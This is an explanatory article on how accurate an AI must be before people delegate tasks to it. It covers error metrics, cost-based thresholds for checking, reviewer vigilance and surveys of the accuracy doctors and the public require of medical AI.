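# How accurate AI must be before people delegate tasks to it, and how the threshold varies by domain

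## What an error-rate threshold is

An error-rate threshold is the highest error rate at which a person or an institution will let an artificial intelligence (AI) system do a task. It varies widely between tasks. Suppose an AI drafts internal emails about meeting rooms and gets something wrong in 5% of them. Many office workers would keep using it because they read each draft before sending it, and if they missed a wrong room number, a few colleagues would lose a few minutes and a second email would fix the mistake. Hardly anyone would accept the same 5% error rate from an AI that renews prescriptions for a blood thinner. Out of a thousand patients, fifty would receive a wrong dose or a drug they should have stopped taking, and some of them might bleed or have a stroke before anyone noticed the error.

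*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), lists eleven characteristics of a task that affect how to delegate it. The email and the prescription differ mostly in three of them. Criticality is how severe the consequences are when the task goes wrong. Verifiability is how difficult and expensive it is to check the result. Anyone can compare a room number with the calendar, but checking a prescription renewal may require the patient's history, other medicines and recent laboratory tests. Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. Small changes in a task can alter these properties. For example, drafting an email is reversible until someone sends it to an outsider. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) defines a high-stakes system as one in which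 errors have severe consequences and people have little chance to reverse them.

### Degrees of delegation

Delegation means letting an AI's output take effect, with or without a human check. Writers on AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks using software tools) use similar definitions. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) describes delegation as a transfer of the authority to execute a task, and Tomašev and colleagues add responsibility for the task, which brings in accountability for the outcome. Using AI only to inform a person's decision is assistance rather than delegation. The boundary is less firm in practice, since a doctor who accepts every suggestion without reading it has in effect delegated the decision.

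From least to most, the degrees run as follows:

- The AI advises. A person decides and acts, and is free to ignore the advice. This is assistance.
- The AI acts after approval. It prepares each action, and nothing happens until a person releases it.
- The AI acts and a person reviews every action later. Errors take effect, but someone has a chance to find and correct them.
- The AI acts and a person spot-checks a sample.
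- The AI acts alone.

Unlike full review, spot checks are mainly a way to estimate an AI's error rate and notice if it rises, because someone who examines a random 5% of its decisions will find only about one in twenty of its errors. A single contract can reduce the amount of review in stages. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which covers prescription renewals by an AI, physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it goes to the pharmacy, and every renewal for the next 1,000 patients after it does. They then check 5 to 10% of renewals each month.

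Engineers graded automation in this way long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea vehicles. The SAE J3016 standard later defined similar levels for driving automation. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) names five levels after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. These range from an operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help, to an observer, who can only monitor.

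Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before every step, while a weaker one may run unattended on a simple, well-bounded job. A tolerable error rate therefore applies to a system together with its checks. If an AI errs in 5% of cases and a reviewer catches four in five errors before they take effect, 1% of cases still go wrong. An institution that tolerates 1% could accept this system with the reviewer but not without. The 1% figure holds only while the reviewer keeps catching four in five errors, and people who have watched a system succeed for months may start accepting its output without enough checking, which is known as automation bias.

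### Error rates and the other measures

An error rate is the number of wrong outputs divided by the total number of outputs. Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct, so 95% accuracy means a 5% error rate.

Both figures depend on what counts as wrong. A diagnosis is right or wrong, at least in principle, but there is no single correct email. Larwood and colleagues therefore define accuracy as the probability that a system produces an acceptable response to an input drawn from a given mix of cases. Somebody has to decide what is acceptable. The mix also matters, because a system can do well on its test cases and worse on those it handles at work, or worse for one group of people than for another.

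Error rates also depend on what counts as one output. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and needs ten steps to finish a job. If the mistakes occur independently, it finishes about 90% of jobs without a mistake (0.99^10 ≈ 0.904). Its maker could truthfully advertise a 1% error rate, while a customer who counts finished jobs would find an error rate of nearly 10%.

For tasks with a yes-or-no answer, a single error rate mixes two kinds of mistake. The system can miss a true case, which is a false negative, or raise a false alarm, which is a false positive. Statisticians therefore use more specific measures, which Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, define for medical tests:

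- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system finds. Lawyers who use software to search documents call it recall.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that the system correctly leaves alone.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that turn out to be true. Computer scientists call it precision.

Suppose an AI screens 1,000 patients for a disease that 20 of them have. If its sensitivity is 95%, it finds 19 of the 20 ill patients and misses one. If its specificity is 90%, it correctly clears 882 of the 980 healthy patients and raises a false alarm about the other 98.

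| | Ill | Healthy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 19 | 98 | 117 |
| No alarm | 1 | 882 | 883 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The system classifies 19 + 882 = 901 patients correctly, so its overall accuracy is 90.1% and its error rate is 9.9%. But only 19 of its 117 alarms are true, a positive predictive value of about 16%, so a patient who triggers an alarm is still probably healthy. A patient the system clears is almost certainly healthy, since 882 of the 883 cleared patients are.

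A program that declares everybody healthy would be right about 980 of 1,000 patients, which is 98% accuracy, but it would miss all 20 who are ill. A hospital that insisted on "no more than 5% errors" would reject the useful system and accept this worthless one. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch et al., 2026) makes the same point about melanoma. This skin cancer is so rare in the general population that a program that never detects it could score close to the 99.8% accuracy that one app's makers claimed.

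The positive predictive value also depends on how common the disease is. Monaghan and colleagues give the general formula:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of people tested who have the condition, here 2%. In a specialist clinic where 200 of every 1,000 patients are ill, the same AI would raise 190 true alarms and 80 false ones, so about 70% of its alarms would be true, even though its sensitivity and specificity have not changed. Monaghan and colleagues treat these two measures as stable for practical purposes, while granting that they can shift somewhat with the population. The same software may therefore easily meet a limit on the share of alarms that are false in one place but be unable to meet it in another.

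Sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other. Many screening systems produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a cut-off that somebody has chosen. Suppose the hospital lowers the cut-off until the AI finds all 20 ill patients, and specificity falls to 80%. The AI now raises 196 false alarms, and its error rate roughly doubles to 19.6%. One more patient gets treatment, but 98 more healthy people get a fright and a follow-up test. Whether that is worth it depends on how bad each kind of mistake is, and the plain error rate weights them equally.

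All these measures require knowing whether each patient has the condition. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) defines the reference standard as the best available method for establishing this. Often there is no such standard, or it is too expensive to apply to everyone, so evaluators instead use the agreement rate, which is how often a human reviewer endorses the AI's decision. The "physician concordance rate", a benchmark in the Utah agreement, is a measure of this kind.

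An agreement rate does not measure accuracy because, as the FDA warns, two tests can agree and both be wrong. In the example above, a hurried doctor who endorsed all 1,000 outputs would produce an agreement rate of 100%, despite the missed patient and the 98 false alarms. Disagreement does not prove the AI wrong either, because the reviewer may be mistaken.

### Absolute and relative thresholds

An error-rate threshold can be absolute or relative. An absolute threshold is a fixed number, such as "under 1% errors". A relative threshold, such as "better than the average specialist", depends on the human baseline, which is the error rate of the people who do the task now. Someone therefore has to measure that rate. If specialists misread 15% of scans, an AI that misreads 12% meets the relative threshold but not the absolute one. If specialists misread 0.5%, an AI that misreads 0.8% meets the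 absolute threshold but not the relative one.

When there are two kinds of error, "better" needs a definition. Suppose specialists who examined the same 1,000 patients would find 17 of the 20 ill ones and raise 49 false alarms, while the AI finds 19 and raises 98. The specialists do better if all mistakes count equally (52 against 99), but the AI does better if only missed patients count (1 against 3). Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues ask whether a system should have to beat people on one measure or on all of them, and how to allow for uncertainty in the measurements. With only 20 ill patients, the difference between 19 and 17 could easily be luck.

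A threshold based on human performance also depends on which humans are measured. The average practitioner is the natural baseline when an AI would take over work now spread across a whole profession, because matching the average leaves patients as a group no worse off, though those who would have seen a good doctor get worse care. The best practitioner is a stricter baseline but sees few of the patients, so a system that falls short of it may still improve on the care most people get.

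A third candidate for comparison is whoever is available. In its proposal to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic points to rural counties with no provider, where the alternative to an AI renewal may be a long journey or a gap in treatment. This seems the most relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to use the system tomorrow, because it compares the AI with what would otherwise happen. But it also means that an AI has to meet a lower standard where the existing service is worse, so the places with the fewest doctors could end up with the least reliable AI systems.

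The baseline also depends on the AI's role. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues imagine a hospital where dermatologists examine high-risk patients every year, while everyone else relies on a general practitioner to notice a suspicious mole. An AI that replaced the dermatologists' examinations would have to outperform dermatologists, but one that supplemented visits to the general practitioner could be useful at a lower level of performance.

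### Stated, written and revealed thresholds

Evidence about thresholds comes in three forms. A stated threshold is the error rate people say they would accept when asked, usually in a survey. A written threshold is an error limit in a law, standard, contract or trial protocol. A revealed threshold is the error rate people accept in practice, which an observer infers from what they delegate and leave unchecked.

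Stated thresholds are the easiest to collect, but respondents lose nothing by demanding perfection and may never have used the system in question. Written thresholds are binding, so their drafters have a reason to consider what is achievable, but also a reason to avoid numbers. For instance, the European Union's AI Act requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" from high-risk systems but does not specify the level.

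Revealed thresholds require the most interpretation. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) proposes studying delegation through logs of how much control people hand over, what they check afterwards, and whether they notice problems and take control back. All three matter because someone who hands over a lot of control but steps in promptly may be supervising better than someone who hands over little and checks nothing. The same behaviour can also have different causes. A clerk may leave an AI's work unchecked because they trust it or because they don't have time to check it.

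Even a clear record of people's behaviour gives only a bound on their threshold. If a manager knows that a system errs in 5% of cases and lets it run unchecked, the manager's threshold is at least 5%. If the manager believes the figure is 1%, the same decision shows only that the manager tolerates at least 1%, and the business gets five times as many errors as the manager thinks. A refusal to delegate is also ambiguous, because the manager may find the error rate too high, worry about liability, or simply enjoy the work.

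The three kinds of threshold can differ within a single institution. A clinic's doctors might say in a survey that they would accept no more than one wrong renewal in a thousand. The clinic's contract with the software company might require 98% agreement with physicians, which limits disagreement directly but error only indirectly. The doctor on duty might approve all 200 renewals waiting at the end of a shift in ten minutes.

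## Calculating a threshold from the costs of errors and checking

An institution that can put a price on mistakes can calculate its own error-rate threshold. For example, an insurer might be deciding whether to have an AI assess claims instead of clerks. A clerk costs c_h per claim and gets a share e_h of claims wrong; the corresponding figures for the AI are c_a and e_a. A wrong assessment that nobody catches costs L, including refunds, lawsuits and lost customers.

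### Delegation without checks

On average a claim costs c_h + e_h × L when a clerk assesses it, and c_a + e_a × L when the AI does so unchecked. The AI is the cheaper of the two when

e_a < e_h + (c_h − c_a)/L

The right-hand side is the threshold for unchecked delegation, which is the human error rate plus an allowance for the money the AI saves. The allowance shrinks as mistakes become more expensive. Suppose an insurer's clerk costs $50 per claim and gets 5% of claims wrong, while the AI costs $1 per claim. If an uncaught mistake costs $100, the threshold is 5% + 49% = 54%, so the insurer saves money overall even if the AI gets half the claims wrong. If a mistake costs $100,000, the $49 saving adds only about 0.05 percentage points, and the threshold is 5.05%.

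Higher stakes therefore push the threshold down towards the human error rate but not below it, because they make the clerk's mistakes more expensive too. If each mistake costs $100,000, a claim costs $5,050 on average when a clerk handles it and $1,001 when an AI that errs 1% of the time does. An insurer that waited for a perfect AI would lose the difference on every claim in the meantime.

If both error rates are known, the inequality can be rearranged to show how serious a mistake must be before the AI stops being worth using. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, does this for an experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task chosen to lie just beyond what GPT-4 did well. Consultants working alone took 37.7 minutes and were wrong 15.5% of the time, while those with GPT-4 took 30.9 minutes and were wrong 29.4% of the time. Using GPT-4 therefore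 saved 6.8 minutes per task but added 13.9 wrong answers per hundred, so it was worthwhile only if someone could catch and correct a wrong answer in less than about 49 minutes. Lijo doubts that many clients would agree to that tradeoff.

The derivation assumes that an AI's mistake costs the same as a clerk's. It may cost more, perhaps because one fault repeats across thousands of claims, or because courts and customers forgive it less. If it costs ten times as much, the high-stakes threshold falls from about 5% to about 0.5%. An institution may therefore be right to demand far better than human accuracy, but it needs a reason to think that the AI's errors cost more than human errors. The formula also uses only averages, so an insurer that could go bankrupt after a single bad month would want an extra safety margin.

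### When checking pays

Now let a reviewer check every AI assessment. Each check costs v and catches a share d of the errors, and each caught error costs r to repair. The average cost of a claim becomes

c_a + v + e_a × [d × r + (1 − d) × L]

The insurer pays v every time, but a check saves money only when there is an error and the reviewer catches it, and then it saves L − r. Checking is therefore worth its cost when

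e_a > v/(d × (L − r))

In this example, each check costs the insurer $10, checks catch 80% of mistakes, and each caught mistake costs $20 to repair. If an uncaught mistake costs $100, checking saves money only when the error rate is above 15.6%. If it costs $100,000, checking saves money until the error rate falls to about 1 in 8,000.

The last column of the table gives the highest error rate at which a checked AI costs no more than an unchecked clerk, including the cost of errors. That rate is (c_h − c_a − v + e_h × L)/(d × r + (1 − d) × L).

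| Cost of an uncaught error | Unchecked AI beats clerk below | Checking pays above | Checked AI beats clerk below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 54% | 15.6% | always |
| $1,000 | 9.9% | 1.3% | 41% |
| $10,000 | 5.5% | 0.13% | 27% |
| $100,000 | 5.05% | 0.0125% | 25% |

The "always" in the first row depends on the assumption that a repair costs $20 however often the AI is wrong. A $10 check and a $20 repair together cost less than a $50 clerk, so under that assumption even an AI that is wrong every time would save money. In practice, a reviewer who saw only wrong assessments would end up redoing them from scratch, at roughly the clerk's full cost.

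At high stakes, an AI can be wrong on a quarter of tasks and still match the clerk, because a reviewer who catches four in five of its errors leaves 5% of tasks wrong, the same as the clerk. This comparison favors the AI because nobody checks the clerk. If the same reviewer checked both, at the same cost and with the same success, the AI's threshold at $100,000 would drop from 25% back to about 5.2%. The 25% threshold applies only where people now work unchecked and the institution would not start checking them.

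Either way, checking is worth much more when mistakes are expensive. If the AI gets 5% of claims wrong, the $10 check loses $6.80 per claim when a mistake costs $100 and gains about $3,990 per claim when a mistake costs $100,000.

*The Checking Problem* (2026), which deals with regulated firms, argues that the cost of checking a task relative to the cost of doing it determines whether delegation makes economic sense. Copying a date out of a contract takes a while and confirming it takes seconds, so a tool that does the copying saves time even if someone reviews everything. Checking a judgement about whether the contract is fair takes nearly as long as making that judgement, so full review uses up the saving.

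The cost of an error can differ between fields in the same document. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar rule for each field that an AI reads, and allows for errors that remain after review. Review is worthwhile when the AI's chance of being right is below 1 − (error rate after review) − (cost of review)/(cost of an error). If reviewers leave 1% of fields wrong and a review costs $1, a field whose error costs $50 needs review whenever the AI's chance of being right is below 97%. For a field whose error costs $5, the cut-off is 79%. A single cut-off for a whole invoice would therefore send some fields to review unnecessarily or miss others that need it.

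Reviewers can also decide how long to look. Lijo models checking as a search in which the chance of having missed an error falls exponentially with time. If it takes 5 minutes on average to find an error that is there, 10 minutes to repair it and 600 minutes to deal with one that escapes, checking is worthwhile above an error rate of 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%, which has the same form as the break-even above. A well-informed reviewer spends about 16 minutes on a draft from an AI that errs 20% of the time and about 4 minutes when it errs 2% of the time, and in both cases 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A more accurate AI therefore reduces review time but not the rate of escaped errors, until its own error rate falls below the threshold and checking is no longer worthwhile. The escaped-error rate stays exactly constant because the search is exponential, and Lijo finds that it drifts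 with other search patterns.

### When checkers slacken

These calculations treat the catch rate d as constant, and much of the case for checked delegation at high stakes depends on it. If d falls from 80% to 40%, the highest error rate at which a checked AI costs less than the clerk falls from 25% to 8.4% when each mistake costs $100,000. An insurer that kept using an AI with a 25% error rate would then pay about $15,000 per claim, three times what the clerk costs.

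Overload is one cause of a falling catch rate. Naito (2026) points out in *Flow-by-Flow* that when reviewing all the output would take more time than reviewers have, they must skip or skim items, and they catch a smaller share of the errors. Suppose a team can properly review 1,000 claims a week, the AI errs in 5% of them, and the team catches 40 of the 50 errors. If the AI starts producing 2,000 claims a week at the same error rate and the team leaves half of them unread, the team still catches 40 errors but misses 60, six times as many as before. The overall catch rate falls from 80% to 40%.

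Reviewers must also be motivated to check carefully. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School describe a "human-AI contracting paradox", in which it costs more to keep supervisors vigilant as the AI improves. Suppose a careful check costs a reviewer $5 worth of effort. The insurer cannot observe that effort, so it pays a bonus for every claim that turns out to be right. Checking improves the reviewer's chance of a bonus only when the AI has made an error that the reviewer would catch. With a 5% error rate and an 80% catch rate, that is 4% of claims, so the bonus must be at least $125 (4% of $125 is $5). If the AI's error rate falls to 0.5%, the bonus must be at least $1,250, and the insurer pays it on nearly every claim, because nearly every claim is right anyway. Fining reviewers for missed errors would be cheaper, but few employees could pay a fine of that size for one mistake.

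The cost of checking, v, therefore rises as the AI's error rate falls. With a fixed $10 check and $100,000 mistakes, checking saved money until the error rate fell to 1 in 8,000, but under this bonus scheme it stops saving money at about 0.9%, or 1 in 110. If the AI's error rate improved from 1% to 0.8%, the insurer would stop checking, and uncaught errors would rise from 0.2% of claims to 0.8%.

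Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists three responses that may be rational for a firm in this position. The firm can limit or delay its use of AI, rely on the AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* develops a related formal model in which overseers relax as the AI's quality rises.

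Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove that no pay scheme can solve this problem if it depends only on the accuracy of the finished work. When pay is proportional to the number of correct outputs, the pay needed to sustain effort grows at least as fast as one divided by the AI's error rate. Other accuracy-based schemes may slow this growth, but the required pay still has no upper limit.

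Their remedy is to plant errors. The insurer could replace the AI's assessment with a known wrong one in 5% of claims and pay $125 for each planted error a reviewer corrects. A careful check still earns the reviewer $5 on average, but the insurer pays out on only 4% of claims, so the scheme costs it $5 per claim instead of nearly $125. That cost stays the same as the AI improves. The scheme works only if reviewers can't recognise the planted errors without doing the check, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes the AI has made.

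These models assume that people respond only to pay. Many accountants and doctors check carefully because they take pride in their work or fear losing their licence, which should weaken the effect. How much it weakens has to be measured, but *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found that people put in less effort when they saw a confident prediction from an AI.

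Reviewers may also be wrong about the AI's error rate. Lijo tested this with an Anthropic model that reviewed short financial briefs containing nine figures each. The model was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error it let through as a loss of 10 hours, so checking all nine figures was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs contained an error. When the true rate was 30% and the model was told so, no wrong figure got through. When it was told the rate was 3%, it looked up nothing in 29 of 40 briefs, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure. Under those time values, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. This test of one AI reviewer with explicit time values is poor evidence about people, but it is relevant to firms that use one AI to check another.

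### Workers and institutions

So far the insurer has decided what to delegate and what to check. In many offices the worker decides, and the employer sees only the result. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this case. For each task, a worker chooses whether to use an AI and how much effort to spend checking its output. A worker who finds an error redoes the task by hand. Workers gain from success, lose from failure and count their own effort as a loss. The institution's gains and losses are typically larger, and only part of the worker's effort counts as a loss to it. Workers differ in how efficiently they do the task and how reliably they catch the AI's errors, but nobody in the basic model is biased or misinformed.

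A worker who gains by delegating one task gains by delegating every task of that kind, so the model has three possible outcomes: the worker does all the tasks by hand, delegates them all and checks the results, or delegates them all without checking. A tiny difference in ability can change which outcome applies to a worker.

In the paper's default settings, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the institution. Delegating without checking lowers the success rate by ten percentage points, so the worker loses 1.4 units per task. A worker who is poor at checking will therefore delegate if doing the task by hand takes more than 1.4 units of effort. Such a worker who needs 1.39 units does every task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time, while one who needs 1.41 delegates everything, checks nothing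 and succeeds 65% of the time. Delegating leaves the second worker better off by only 0.01 units per task, but the institution loses 2.6 units per task through worse results and gets back only about 0.4 through saved effort.

Improvements in the AI can lower quality for the same reason. If the AI's success rate rises from 65% to 70%, unchecked delegation becomes attractive to a poor checker for whom manual work takes only 1 unit of effort. That worker stops working by hand, and their success rate drops from 75% to 70%. A small improvement in checking skill can also lower quality. When manual work takes 1.2 units of effort, such an improvement leads a worker to switch to checked delegation while they still catch only about a quarter of the AI's errors, and their success rate falls to about 72%. Workers who are good at checking do improve with AI, and the institution gains from them. Huang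 and colleagues find that rewarding workers for checking that an employer can observe leads more of them to check and narrows the range of abilities in which quality falls.

To show how an institution might fit the model to its own records, Huang and colleagues use data on a clinician reading 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases when working alone and in 39.5% when shown the AI's output, while the AI alone did so in 36.8%. The clinician took about a third less time with the AI and, as estimated using the model, caught only 9% of its errors. These results are consistent with a worker saving time in a way that harms the institution, but the accuracy percentages correspond to 17, 15 and 14 cases, so chance could easily account for the differences. Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration, not a test of the model.

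### Tasks with many steps

The e_a in these formulas is the error rate for a whole job, which rises with the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 61% of 50-step jobs without a mistake (0.99^50 ≈ 0.605). At 99.9% per step, it finishes about 95% without a mistake. If a spoiled job costs $1,000, the limit for unchecked delegation is a 9.9% error rate per job (see the table above). To stay within that limit on a 50-step job, the agent can err in no more than about 0.2% of steps.

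A reviewer who catches four in five mistakes after every step cuts the error rate per step from 1% to 0.2%, so about 90% of jobs finish with no remaining mistakes. But fifty checks at $10 each come to $500, ten times what the clerk charges for the entire job. It makes more sense to use cheap automatic tests between steps and reserve human checks for points where a mistake would become hard to undo, such as just before the agent sends a payment.

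The 61% figure assumes that mistakes occur at random, but some jobs are much harder than others. If 1% of steps still went wrong and all the mistakes fell in a tenth of the jobs, five to a job, the other 90% of jobs would have none. An agent may also notice and fix its own mistakes. An institution therefore learns more by measuring the error rate on finished jobs than by calculating it from the error rate per step.

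### Releasing only some answers

Errors tend to be concentrated in hard cases, so an AI can be too unreliable for a whole task but reliable enough for part of it. An AI that errs in 20% of claims overall might err in 2% of the easier 60% and in 47% of the rest. If each mistake costs $1,000, the overall error rate is too high for unchecked delegation, but the rate on the easier claims is well below the threshold. In selective delegation, the AI releases only the answers it rates as sound, and the rest go to a person.

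The engineer C. K. Chow worked out the underlying rule for machines that read printed characters, in papers published in 1957 and 1970. Chow gave the machine a "reject option", which let it leave a smudged letter to a human. The best policy is to reject whenever the chance of error exceeds the ratio of the cost of a rejection to the cost of a mistake. For the insurer, handing a claim to a clerk costs c_h + e_h × L, so the AI should release its answer when its chance of being wrong is below e_h + c_h/L. This is the first threshold applied to each claim separately, but without the AI's own cost, because the insurer has already paid for the attempt.

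A threshold rule with two cut-offs suits cases where both a cheap check and an expensive one are available. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) proves that the best policy can be to accept an output when the cheap check gives it a high score, reject it when the score is low, and use the expensive check only in between. Agarwal and colleagues use experimental data to reach a similar policy of automating the cases where the AI is confident and giving people the uncertain ones. They estimate that also showing people the AI's predictions adds almost nothing. In a discussion summarised in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon treats judging when to let an AI take a task as a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its work.

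All of this depends on the AI's confidence tracking its accuracy. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, tested a system in which one AI model answered questions about company financial reports and a second, stronger model scored each answer from 0 to 1. If the score fell below a cut-off, the first model revised its answer and tried again, up to a set number of rounds. Answers that never passed went to a human expert. On 1,476 difficult questions the results were as follows:

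| Cut-off | Rounds allowed | Share of questions automated | Error rate among released answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1 | 31.71% | 13.46% |
| 0.90 | 2 | 62.87% | 14.44% |
| 1.00 | 1 | 2.17% | 6.25% |
| 1.00 | 10 | 18.29% | 1.48% |

A score of 0.90 did not mean a 90% chance of being right. Extra rounds made the results worse at this cut-off, because about a quarter of the answers that first passed after the opening round were wrong. Revision often produced incorrect answers that still passed the second model's check. At a cut-off of 1.00, the extra rounds helped, and the system released 270 answers, of which four were wrong. Four errors is a small number to base a rate on, and on these difficult questions Cho and Sun's statistical procedure would not certify the policy against a 5% limit even with 800 expert evaluations.

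The better cut-off depends on how much a mistake costs. This example uses the insurer's costs and a clerk who charges $50 per question and errs on 5% of the questions the AI passes over. When a mistake costs $100, the loose cut-off with two rounds costs about $31 per question and the strict one with ten rounds about $46, compared with $55 for the clerk alone. When a mistake costs $1,000, the loose cut-off costs about $129, the strict one about $85, and the clerk alone $100. The strict cut-off becomes cheaper than the loose one when a mistake costs more than about $340. These figures probably make the strict cut-off look slightly better than it is, since the questions it leaves to the clerk are likely to be the ones on which clerks err most.

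A language model can also decline to answer without a second model scoring its answers. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures how often models do this on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The firm's "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of declining to answer, counting only the questions it does not answer correctly.

The hallucination rate leaves out the questions a model got right, so it differs from the share of the model's answers that are wrong. A model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses wrong on half of the other questions gives 5 wrong answers per hundred questions, which is about 5% of the answers it gives. A model that knows 40% and guesses wrong on only 11% of the others gives between 6 and 7 wrong answers per hundred questions, but these make up about 14% of its answers because it answers fewer questions. An institution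 with a 10% limit on errors could use the first model's answers unchecked but would have to check the second's, even though the second has a much lower hallucination rate.

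## Surveys of the accuracy people require in medicine and at work

The insurer in the previous section could calculate its threshold because it knew what a mistake cost. Patients and doctors seldom have such figures, so researchers ask them how accurate an AI would have to be. Apart from surveys about driverless cars, most of these surveys are about medicine.

### Error rates people say they would accept

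Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI*, describe a questionnaire that they posted in 2025 to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 adults in Sweden. About 225 physicians (45%) and 155 members of the public (31%) replied. The questionnaire described three tasks: deciding which patients with chest pain to refer, doing the same for sore throats, and detecting heart attacks on an electrocardiogram (ECG). For each task it gave the current human performance, and respondents wrote down how many cases an AI should be allowed to miss or refer unnecessarily. For chest pain the results were as follows:

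| | Nurse today | Physicians' demand | Public's demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies referred, per 100 emergencies | 84 | at least 95 | 100 |
| Unnecessary referrals, per 100 patients who need none | 66 | at most 50 | at most 50 |

The public's figure of 100 is presumably a median, since an average of 100 would mean that every respondent asked for perfection. No hospital could confirm that an AI meets that standard, because an AI that caught all 300 emergencies in a trial might still have a true miss rate of about 1%.

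These demands allow many errors, even though they sound severe. Suppose 1,000 people report chest pain and 100 of them have an emergency. The nurse misses 16 emergencies and refers 594 people unnecessarily, so 61% of the nurse's decisions are wrong. An AI that barely met the physicians' demands would miss 5 emergencies and refer 450 people unnecessarily, so 45.5% of its decisions would be wrong. Physicians would therefore accept an AI that is wrong almost half the time, as long as nearly all its mistakes are unnecessary referrals.

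Sore throats are rarely dangerous, so they offer a rough test of whether the accuracy people require depends on the stakes. Arvidsson and colleagues found that both groups wanted the AI to be more accurate than the human figure in all three vignettes, including the sore throat. Stakes may still affect the size of the margin, since the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* describes expectations as especially high in serious situations such as chest pain. By the cost calculation, an AI that is cheaper than a nurse can be worth using on a low-stakes task even if it is less accurate. But the question was about accuracy alone, so respondents had no saving to weigh against a few more errors.

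Doctors also set strict limits for themselves. In *The conundrum of acute chest pain in general practice*, a nationwide Dutch survey, most general practitioners would accept a missed-diagnosis rate of 0.1 to 1.0% for acute coronary syndrome, the group of conditions that includes heart attacks, while the estimated actual rate is 0.5 to 5.0%. Some of the strictness in the Swedish answers is therefore probably due to chest pain rather than AI.

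*Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?* (Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey about a much less dangerous condition, knee osteoarthritis. The radiology department of Bispebjerg-Frederiksberg Hospital in Copenhagen had begun using an AI to diagnose the condition on X-rays. The AI got the first patient wrong, and the team had not settled how many mistakes would be too many. At a morning conference in February 2022, the team used a phone app to ask radiologists, radiographers, secretaries and administrators how often human readers may make mistakes when reporting on knee osteoarthritis, and then how often AI models may. On average, the 44 people in the analysis accepted errors in 11.3% of cases from humans and 6.8% from AI.

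Staff disagreed widely, and the standard deviation of the answers about AI (8.8 points) was larger than their average. Lenskjold and colleagues excluded as an outlier a 45th person who would have accepted an error rate of 30% from humans and 80% from AI. Including that person would raise the average for AI to about 8.4% and narrow the gap between the averages for humans and AI from 4.5 points to 3.3.

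In an earlier validation, the same AI had erred in 13% of cases, nearly twice the limit the staff set for it. Human readers err in 10 to 14% of cases on this kind of task, which also exceeds that limit. The department had nevertheless tolerated the AI's error rate and let it sort patients without immediate supervision, though a radiologist or a trained radiographer read every image later.

### The average or the best specialist

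Some researchers ask doctors to compare AI with their colleagues, because many doctors would find it hard to name the accuracy they require as a percentage. *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence* (Scheetz, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) collected 632 responses in mid-2019 from eye specialists, dermatologists, radiologists and radiation oncologists in Australia and New Zealand. For disease screening, 64.1% wanted an AI to outperform the average specialist, and 80.1% wanted the same of an AI that helps a specialist reach a diagnosis.

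Eye specialists were the least demanding. Only 10.5% of them said a screening AI must beat the best specialist, compared with about 21% of the other groups. Eye specialists were also more than twice as likely to use AI in their daily practice. Familiarity with AI may have lowered their standards, or they may have had better tools available.

Partridge, Janda and colleagues (2025), in *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Dermatology*, put similar questions to 122 Australian dermatologists in 2024:

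| Performance required of the AI | Melanoma screening by non-specialists | Decision support for a dermatologist |
|---|---|---|
| Better than the best dermatologist | 14.8% | 22.1% |
| Equal to the best | 23.0% | 30.3% |
| Better than the average | 23.8% | 18.0% |
| Equal to the average | 24.6% | 18.9% |
| Equal to the worst | 7.4% | 4.1% |
| No answer | 6.6% | 6.6% |

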